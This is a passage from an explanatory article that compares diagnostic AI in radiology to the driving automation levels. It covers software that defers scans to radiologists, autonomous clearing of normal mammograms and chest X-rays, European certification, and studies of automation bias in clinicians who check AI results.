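If the radiologist is in the hospital, trying the software first adds only two minutes to the patient's wait. If the hospital has sent the radiologist home because it has the software, the patient waits 27 minutes longer than he would have without it, and 25 of those minutes come from the change in staffing. The hospital could phone the radiologist as soon as any scan begins. But if the software defers one scan in ten to the radiologist, nine in ten calls would be unnecessary, and the radiologist might respond more slowly over time. Liang and colleagues describe the same problem with requests to take over that reach drivers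 too early.

This is a handover in the Level 3 sense, because the patient may come to harm if a particular human doesn't respond promptly. But while a Level 3 car holds its lane and keeps its distance from other traffic as the user gets ready, the diagnostic software does nothing for the patient during the transition. Doctors and nurses can support the patient's breathing and blood pressure, but they can't stop the damage from a clot they haven't yet treated.

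The radiologist also has to start the case from the beginning. A driver who takes over is already partway along the route, whereas software that defers has produced no diagnosis to build on. It may have marked a suspicious area, which could save the radiologist some time, but those marks come from software that has just failed to interpret the scan. Reading the scan will probably take about as long as it would have without the software.

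If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, a car built to the United Nations regulation stops itself. A hospital can write an escalation rule that sends an unanswered call to a second radiologist and then to another hospital. This makes it more likely that someone will read the scan, but the patient's condition can still worsen during the wait.

A doctor is at the bedside throughout, but SAE International requires the fallback user to be qualified to drive as well as receptive, and an emergency doctor may not be able to spot a small bleed on a scan. The doctor can see that the man's arm is weak, but that is a sign of the stroke, not of a software error. If the software had confidently and wrongly reported no bleeding, the doctor would have had little reason to wake the radiologist and might have given the drug.

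### The case for calling deferral a handover

There is still a good argument for treating deferral as conditional autonomy. The defining feature of Level 3 is that a prepared human must respond when the system reaches its limit. The response has to come within seconds only because cars move quickly. A radiologist who is on duty, has agreed to read deferred scans within an hour and knows that they are coming is prepared in this sense, and takes responsibility for the case at a definite moment.

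A radiologist may be better prepared to take over than a driver. A driver may have to put down a phone, find the pedals and make sense of fast traffic in ten seconds. A radiologist is often already at a workstation reading other scans, and can compare older images or ask a colleague before deciding. For cases that can wait an hour, deferring to a radiologist is probably safer than handing control to a driver.

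This view describes the roles correctly, and hospitals can use it to check whether they have an equivalent of a Level 3 user. They do not if deferred scans go onto a shared list with no named reader and no deadline, because nobody is prepared to take over. But the argument supports the Level 3 label only when the deadline matters to the patient's safety. If a scan can safely wait until next week, a radiologist still has to read it, but the software does not need someone standing by. The same software could therefore be at Level 4 in a screening programme and at Level 3 in an emergency department. In both settings, even a prepared radiologist cannot help with the errors that the software never refers, and these could be equally serious.

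### Remote assistance

The driving standard also includes *remote assistance*, which resembles deferral more closely than fallback does. A person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but does not steer or brake. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to continue.

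This is very close to diagnosis, because a machine that cannot classify something in an image waits in a safe state while a person looks at the same image and classifies it. The assistant does not have to be in the car or ready to grab the wheel, and the vehicle remains at Level 4 because it does not depend on the assistant to stay safe. Deferral in a screening programme has all of these features, but deferral in the stroke case does not, because the patient is not safe while the software waits for an answer.

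Remote assistance for a vehicle and deferral to a clinician differ mainly in who finishes the job. After a remote assistant identifies an object as a bag, the vehicle completes its own trip, whereas after a deferral the clinician usually reads the whole scan and makes the diagnosis. An exact medical counterpart of remote assistance would be software that sends a clinician a narrow question, such as whether a pale patch on a mammogram is just a fold of skin, and then writes the report itself.

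Answering one question would take a radiologist much less time than a full reading, so hospitals might well prefer it. But the radiologist would be looking only at the patch the software had flagged. If that patch was a fold of skin and the tumour was in the other breast, the radiologist could answer correctly and the report could still be wrong. With ordinary deferral, the radiologist examines both breasts and might find the tumour. Starting from the beginning takes time that a stroke patient may not have, but in screening it gives the radiologist a chance to catch errors that the software did not flag.

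## What happens when software decides the clear cases and refers the rest?

Deferral usually depends on the software's score. For a mammogram, this is typically a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means cancer is more likely. The simplest rule has one threshold. For example, the software might report every scan that scores below 0.05 as normal and send the rest to a radiologist. Reporting an examination as normal without any clinician reading it is called *autonomous clearing*. A rule with two thresholds also acts on very high scores and leaves only the scans in between undecided. Researchers call the chosen threshold the software's *operating point*.

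The threshold determines both the share of cases that the software decides and its error rate among them. Suppose software scores 10,000 mammograms, 60 of which show cancer. With a low threshold, it clears 6,000 scans, including 2 with cancer, or one in 3,000. With a higher threshold, it clears 7,500 scans, including 5 with cancer, or one in 1,500. The 1,500 extra scans contain 3 cancers, or one in 500, which is three times the overall rate. A hospital considering the higher threshold should therefore look at the error rate among the extra scans, not the average. How the software would have done on the remaining scans matters much less, because a radiologist reads them.

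### Two thresholds in breast screening

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of this approach. It used past mammograms from the German screening programme, in which two radiologists read every scan independently. The software scored each scan and cleared those below a lower threshold. If a scan scored above an upper threshold and the radiologist had judged it normal, a "safety net" issued a warning. The radiologist decided the rest without seeing the software's score. The researchers set the thresholds on one group of scans and tested them on others, including 82,851 from two sites that had not contributed to the software's training.

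| Arrangement | Normal scans cleared, as a share of all scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist, no software | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Deferral, lower threshold set for 99% sensitivity | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Deferral, lower threshold set for 98% sensitivity | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Deferral, lower threshold set for 97% sensitivity | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
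| Deferral, lower threshold set for 95% sensitivity | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

On its own, the software was worse than the average radiologist. Together, they did better than either alone, because the software decided only the scans it was most accurate on. Clearing a scan can't detect a cancer, so the gain in sensitivity must have come from the safety net. Clearing improves specificity because it removes normal scans that a radiologist might have flagged.

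These results come from a simulation in which radiologists accepted every clearance and warning from the software. Screening had found every cancer in the data, so at least one original reader had noticed each one. The data left out *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed before the next screening round or within a set follow-up period, after being missed or absent at screening. So we can't tell how the software would have handled cancers that both readers missed. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software, paid for the study, and its co-founder Stefan Bunk co-wrote the paper.

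Leibig and colleagues proposed keeping the radiologist, who would approve a normal report filled in by the software. Grand Challenge, an online catalogue of medical imaging software, still described Vara's product this way in March 2025.

### A rule that takes the clinician into account

Referring a doubtful scan helps only if the clinician is more likely than the software to be right about it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) presents CoDoC, a system that learns when this is the case. For each past patient, CoDoC needs the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true answer, such as a biopsy result. From these it estimates how often the software and the clinician are each right at a given score.

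Suppose the software flags any scan scoring above 0.5 as cancer, and that of 100 past scans with scores near 0.4, 20 came from patients with cancer. The software called all 100 normal, so it was correct on 80. Radiologists found 15 of the cancers and wrongly flagged 8 healthy patients, so they were correct on 87. CoDoC would therefore send scans with scores near 0.4 to a radiologist.

Suppose 60 of 100 scans with scores near 0.6 show cancer. The software flags all 100, so it is right about 60. Radiologists find only 40 of the cancers but correctly clear 20 healthy patients, so they are also right about 60. If missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm, the software should decide these cases, even though its scores are close to the threshold. A rule that refers every uncertain score would send them to a radiologist instead.

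CoDoC refers scans with a given score when λ*S* + (1 − λ)*P* is greater than zero. *S* and *P* are the changes in the combined system's sensitivity and specificity from referring those scans, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity counts. Leibig and colleagues also considered the radiologists' accuracy when they chose their thresholds, so the two methods are similar in this respect. CoDoC's main improvement is to smooth its estimates across neighbouring scores, which helps when there are few past cases. Dvijotham and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods when there was plenty of data, but CoDoC did better when there were only 26 cancers to learn from.

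On past scans from 25,856 British women, CoDoC had a specificity of 96.9%, compared with 96.1% for the usual two readers and arbitration, at a similar sensitivity. It also cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. On chest X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial programs that look for signs of tuberculosis. But the other two were so much better than the radiologists that no rule based on their scores would have helped much, even one fitted to the test cases themselves. A hospital using one of those two programs would gain little accuracy by referring doubtful scans to similar radiologists.

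This kind of deferral has no close equivalent in the driving levels. A Level 3 car issues a request to intervene because it has reached its limits. CoDoC instead compares the software with the human, and may refer a case that the software could have decided reasonably well.

Later work has mostly refined the idea. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the software's uncertainty to a learned rule for referring cases. For detecting fluid around the lungs, this cut the share of patients referred from 69% to 36% at the same accuracy score. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds the option of referring a case with or without the AI's guidance. According to the same paper, researchers in this field usually simulate the clinicians' opinions. CoDoC's tests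 used real readers' decisions, but Google DeepMind (2023) still described the settings as hypothetical, because the system chose between opinions on old scans.

### Why confidence fails on unfamiliar images

A score near 0 or 1 does not show that the software is familiar with that kind of image. Developers train the software to give high scores to the cancers and low scores to the normal scans in their data, but this does not ensure that an unfamiliar kind of image will score in the middle. Suppose the software recognises some cancers by tiny white specks of calcium, and a hospital buys a machine that blurs them. A scan that would have scored 0.60 might now score 0.02, so the software would clear it instead of referring it. Confident errors also occur on more ordinary data. Liu and colleagues found tasks in which their models gave many patients the wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

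*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's mammography software at 12 London screening sites, where it ran in the background without influencing care. The researchers had set its thresholds using scans from 2016. On scans from 2023, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The software still ranked cancers above normal scans about as well as before, but too many scans now scored above the threshold, and the researchers had to change the threshold after about two weeks.

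This error was on the cautious side, and the high recall rate made it easy to notice. If the scores had shifted downward instead, software allowed to clear scans would have cleared more patients with cancer, and its workload figures would have improved.

A hospital can reduce the risk by checking the image before relying on the score. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish study in which the software did not read 10.4% of examinations because they met its exclusion criteria. The screening service also paused changes to its mammography machines during the study. Both precautions resemble enforcing an operational design domain. But they work only for differences that somebody has anticipated, and an ordinary hospital cannot postpone every software update indefinitely.

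Local data can also help. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested mammography software on an American population it had not trained on, the software was less accurate. After CoDoC learned from local cases, it referred more of the scans on which the software was unreliable, and the combination again beat both the software alone and the radiologists alone. Learning from local cases requires patients whose true diagnoses the hospital already knows.

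### Clearing normal chest X-rays in Denmark

Chest X-rays are a harder test than screening mammograms, because hospital patients often have something wrong with them and a single image can show many different conditions. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Three specialist radiologists provided the reference standard, by which 72% of the X-rays were abnormal.

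The software recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. Since it also cleared the ten abnormal X-rays it had missed, one in 13 of its "normal" results was wrong. Only one of the ten had a critical abnormality. The original hospital reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, but this comparison may be a little unfair to the radiologists, who may have left out old or harmless findings because they made no difference to the patient's care.

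A follow-up study of 1,961 patients counted some harmless findings as "unremarkable" and tested several thresholds. The approximate counts below are based on percentages in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*

| Sensitivity setting | Unremarkable X-rays cleared (of 730) | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake (of 1,231) | Share of all X-rays cleared | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
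| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 9% | 1 in 180 |
| 99% | 344 | 12 | 18% | 1 in 30 |
| 98% | 385 | 25 | 21% | 1 in 16 |

Lowering the setting from 99% to 98% lets the software clear about 54 more X-rays, but about 13 of those, nearly one in four, are abnormal. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes one from a 67-year-old woman whose tumour looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The software missed the tumour at the 98% setting but not at 99%. The hospital's radiologist had reported it and referred her for a CT scan.

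The software's mistakes were also more serious on average. When the researchers set it to the same sensitivity as the hospital reports, 87.2%, it made critical misses in 2.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% for radiologists, HCPLive reported. Plesner suggested that radiologists do better here because they know why the patient came in. He concluded that software that clears X-rays on its own must be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the current standard of care. At the settings in the table, the software made fewer critical misses than the hospital reports.

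### A prospective test in Spain

These early studies applied software to old images. In March 2026, researchers in Córdoba published results from AITIC, a prospective study of 31,301 women who attended breast screening between 2022 and 2024. The study compared ordinary double reading with a strategy in which software called Transpara cleared low-risk scans, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under double reading, and recalled 5.5% of women for further tests, compared with 4.8%.

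The extra cancers must come from the scans that radiologists read with AI support, not from clearing, just as the gain in Leibig and colleagues' study came from the safety net. Clearing does harm when a cleared scan contains a cancer. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and ordinary reading missed 54. For most of those 11, only one of the two ordinary readers had spotted the cancer, so they were probably subtle.

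This is much stronger evidence than a simulation on old scans, but every examination in the study also went through ordinary double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone. That was the right way to protect the participants, but it means the study does not show what happens in a clinic where nobody looks at the cleared scans. ScreenPoint Medical states that Transpara's current certificate does not cover autonomous use. ecancer reported that low-risk scans in the Swedish MASAI trial also went to one radiologist.

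### What the European certificates permit

Two products have European certificates for autonomous clearing. Both are in Class IIb, the European Union's second-highest risk class for medical devices.

| | ChestLink (Oxipit) | Autonomous triage (Vara) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified | 2022 | Announced on 2 September 2026 |
| What it may clear | Chest X-rays with no abnormalities | Clearly normal mammograms in organised screening |
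| What happens to the rest | A hospital radiologist reports them | At least one radiologist reads them |
| Main claim by the company | Up to 40% of daily reporting automated | Years of monitoring support safe use without a radiologist |
| Published evidence | Danish hospital study; Finnish study in primary care | Company-funded simulation; large study of AI-supported reading |

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, quotes ChestLink's certificate as covering a "standalone" device for "chest X-ray analysis and reporting". Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes a gradual introduction in which ChestLink first analyses a hospital's old X-rays, then writes preliminary reports that staff check, and finally issues final reports by itself.

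The 40% claim comes from FDAnews' *Oxipit Obtains CE Mark for Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application* (2022), while Oxipit's own explanation says up to 30%. Plesner and colleagues' study found a much lower 7.8%. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from Northwestern University, cites that study as evidence for ChestLink. Part of the gap is due to the patients. Oxipit has primary care in mind, where it estimates that up to 80% of chest X-rays may be normal, so a hospital should not expect the same savings as a family doctor's clinic. In a Finnish study of 10,000 primary-care X-rays, ChestLink cleared 36.4% of the normal ones with a sensitivity of 99.8%, according to Oxipit's summary.

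Vara (2026) calls its product the first breast AI permitted to report screening examinations as normal without a radiologist. The certificate does not cover women who come in with symptoms. Vara attributes the certificate to a monitoring system that can switch a site back to having radiologists read every examination, and it cites the PRAIM study as an important part of the evidence.

The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* examined that evidence and found that it did not closely match the certified use. PRAIM followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites, and radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. But the radiologists still read the scans and chose when to use the AI. PRAIM is good evidence that Vara's software can help a radiologist, and much weaker evidence about what happens when the software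 clears scans alone. Leibig and colleagues' simulation is closer to the certified use, but it has the limits described above. The Next Web also noted that Vara has not named the organisation that assessed the product. AITIC supports the general approach, but it used a competitor's software.

A certificate lets a company sell a product for a particular use, but it does not override national law or oblige a screening programme to adopt the product. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in the United Kingdom, because regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report. They also point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. Two companies could therefore both promise to clear only normal X-rays and mean different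 things.

### Should software read chest X-rays alone?

Two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania, Saurabh Jha and Warren Gefter, debated this question at RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025. Jha argued that hospitals now use most chest X-rays to monitor patients, for instance to check the position of a feeding tube, rather than to diagnose them. In Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, he compares the X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine reports without a pathologist confirming the number. For X-rays taken at the bedside, he would have the software report only where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether a lung has collapsed. He questioned the point of using AI if a radiologist still has to check every image.

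Gefter replied that current AI is not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to interpret every chest X-ray. He cited software reporting an artificial hip on a chest X-ray and referring to earlier scans that did not exist. He also argued that autonomous reading would need continuous, real-time detection of declining performance, which he said did not yet exist. Klenske reports for RSNA that Gefter wanted AI to draft reports and bring together the patient's history and earlier scans, leaving the interpretation to a radiologist.

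Jha is right that checking every result removes most of the savings. His comparison with blood counts works for a narrow question, such as the position of a tube, but less well for the whole image. An X-ray taken to check a tube may also show an early tumour that nobody was looking for, and a cell counter isn't expected to detect unrelated problems in the same way. Nash and colleagues add that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray really is normal.

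Gefter's examples of invented findings are a strong argument against software that writes full reports in free text, but they are less relevant to software that only sorts X-rays into "clearly normal" and "refer". He accepted in the debate that AI does well at narrow tasks such as identifying normal X-rays. He also favoured letting AI read cases in which its findings are highly certain and passing the others to a radiologist, provided that the measure of certainty is valid. The two debaters therefore disagree more about complete autonomy than about referring uncertain cases. In an informal reader poll described in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% sided with Gefter, but the question was about fully autonomous interpretation, not clearing normal cases.

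### The closest driving level

ChestLink and Vara's autonomous triage most resemble Level 4 in a narrow domain. Nobody supervises the examinations they clear, and the scans they refer join the radiologists' ordinary list, as they would have without the software. As with other deferrals, the resemblance to Level 4 holds only while the patient can safely wait. A hospital that relied on ChestLink instead of a radiologist at night would be closer to Level 3.

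Vara compares its product to an aircraft autopilot, with radiologists taking back control when the monitoring system alerts them to do so. This resembles Level 3, except that the handover applies to a whole screening site rather than to a single patient. The radiologists take over the scans that come next but do not automatically review those the software has already cleared.

The software resembles Level 4 least in how its domain is defined. A car's operational design domain consists of conditions that an outsider can check, such as the weather. The certificates include some conditions like these, such as organised screening, but they allow the software to clear only "clearly normal" examinations, and its own score determines which ones those are. If a cancer gets a very low score, the software clears the scan as usual, without detecting that it has left its domain.

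## Can a clinician who checks every result do the job of a supervising driver?

The obvious way to guard against confident errors is to have a clinician check everything the software reports. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes this supportive role for AI as the usual one in medicine today. It corresponds roughly to Level 2 in a car.

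A Level 2 driver can see the car drift and steer it back before any harm is done. A clinician who receives the result "no bleeding" has no such cue and has to read the scan to know whether the result is right.

### What a check costs

A positive result is often quick to check. If software marks a possible lump, a radiologist can look at that spot and judge it. If the software marks nothing, the radiologist has to search the whole image, and nearly all screening results are negative.

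Suppose a radiologist needs 60 seconds to read a mammogram and 5 seconds to read the software's report. Checking 200 normal reports properly takes 3 hours 37 minutes, compared with 3 hours 20 minutes without the software. If the radiologist glances at each image for only 15 seconds, the work takes 67 minutes, but most of the time saved comes from spending less time searching for cancer.

For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without software and at least six weeks later with it. The average time for two readings of an examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds. With the software, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women, so the software,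 which had a high threshold for recall, raised theirs too.

AI doesn't always save clinicians time. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite a study in which reading took 72 seconds with AI and 63 without. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer to make them.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own evidence or judgment. The best-known radiology experiment on it is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the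 next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No hospital would keep software that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. The middle column also doesn't measure how the radiologists would have done unaided, so some of the errors in the last column might have happened anyway.

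Later trials used language models. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half the recommendations contained errors, the loss on the affected cases may have been about twice as large.

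All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Using the AI's advice was optional, and about 70% chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes one of the planted errors. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis, but the AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, citing a muscle test that was not in the case file. A physician could have caught this by comparing the advice with the file, which is much easier than finding a missed tumour on a scan.

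Clinicians who check an AI's answer by its citations, instead of working through the case again, may accept a wrong answer because a source seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, saw an AI's answers with sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. They may also have been less sure of themselves on the questions with convincing sources, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

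Three other experiments found lower rates of harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with trainees in breast imaging. The rates are hard to compare because each has a different denominator.

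| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physician gave up a right answer | 48 decisions in which the AI was wrong and the physician right | 35% |
| Breast-imaging simulation | Trainee changed the patient's management to follow a wrong estimate | Cases with a wrong estimate that the trainee had categorised correctly | 19% |
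| Lung pathology trial | Pathologist adopted a wrong answer, with a loss of accuracy | 120 wrong AI predictions | 10% |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Expert reversed a right judgment after wrong advice | All 560 assessments with AI, whether its advice was right or wrong | 7% |

The trainees in the breast-imaging study had read the image correctly and still changed what they would do for the patient, which is worrying in a different way from the other results. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made their errors larger.

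A clinician may agree with an AI's wrong answer because they would have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 simulated consultations by 13 Spanish family doctors. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 56% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 39% where it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors and software evidently make some of the same mistakes on difficult cases, and a clinician who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to catch it.

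### Does experience protect?

Experience helps most against false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers looking for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. When software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

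Experience helped less when the software wrongly downgraded a suspicious finding. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), radiologists at every level of experience in Dratsch and colleagues' study were equally vulnerable to this error. This may be because a false "normal", unlike a false alarm, gives an expert no specific place to look.

Experts can also be too sceptical of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of examinations of the gullet, examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

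### Supervising software as it fails

Most of these experiments test single pieces of advice. A supervising driver also has to notice when the system as a whole has stopped working properly. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. They classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI they were told was 96% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten.

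The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block and worse than unaided participants in the later ones. By the end, anyone who reversed the AI's answer would have been right every time. Only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and experience made no difference. The researchers had also mismatched sound and picture in the last block, which may explain part of the final drop. Real failures are often more gradual and could be harder to notice.

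Clinicians are often advised to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A Columbia University group found that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. But in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, deciding first did not help overall, and the group that did so performed worse in the last block, with 52% correct compared with 65%. Explaining the AI's predictions has also had disappointing results. Bihorac describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI predictions lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

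Evidence about outcomes may not correct the error either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) asked physicians to treat fictitious patients whom an AI had misclassified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians kept trusting the classification, and in one experiment they failed to notice that the treatment did nothing.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can search for as long as they like (the *low-prevalence effect*). In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time, and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time.

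In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an added case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

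The likely explanation is that people who rarely find a target become less willing to call an ambiguous shape one, and they stop searching sooner. The clinic differed from the laboratory in other ways, but Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists thought the patients were real.

A clinician who checks software is looking for its errors, which may be rarer than the disease. If the software is wrong on one report in 500, a radiologist who checks 200 reports a day will see an error about every two and a half days. Evans and colleagues measured missed cancers, not missed software errors, but people probably also miss a larger share of software errors when those errors are rarer. Improving the software would then leave fewer errors but make a human less likely to catch each one. A Level 2 driver also waits for rare failures,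 but can see the car leave its lane just by watching the road.

### When people and software do better together

Whether adding a clinician to an AI improves the results depends partly on which performs better alone. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the meta-analysis found that combining humans and AI improved the results when humans alone did better than AI, but gave worse results than AI alone when AI was the better of the two.

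Having a radiologist check software's results helps only if the radiologist can tell which disagreements are worth pursuing. Suppose the software is wrong on 100 of 10,000 scans, the radiologist is wrong on 500, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 590 scans, of which the radiologist will be right on 95 and the software on 495. If the radiologist always overrules the software, the number of errors rises from 100 to 500. If the radiologist never does, the check prevents no errors.

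Some trials do show clear gains over clinicians working alone. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. None of these scores exceeded the 87% the AI achieved alone. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

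Having the clinician answer first had an unexpected drawback, because an AI that has already seen the clinician's answer gives a less independent second opinion. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first and 3% of the time when the AI did.

Using software as an extra reader avoids much of the work of checking its results. In one screening programme described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and another reader decided if both judged it normal but the software flagged it. Humans therefore had to check only the software's flags, not its normal results. This arrangement found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. It saves no reading time, however, because the two radiologists still read every mammogram.

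People don't always defer to software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if the reading came from AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a human) because the software raised more false alarms.

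### Should a human check every result?

Jia and colleagues argue that using AI only to support clinicians limits what it can contribute and may lower performance. They point out that there is little evidence that this arrangement improves results overall, and that it always takes a clinician's time. They propose instead that the AI decide some cases alone, a clinician decide others without seeing the AI's answer, and both work on the rest. The choice would depend on the type of task, the patient's history, how serious a mistake would be, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and humans.

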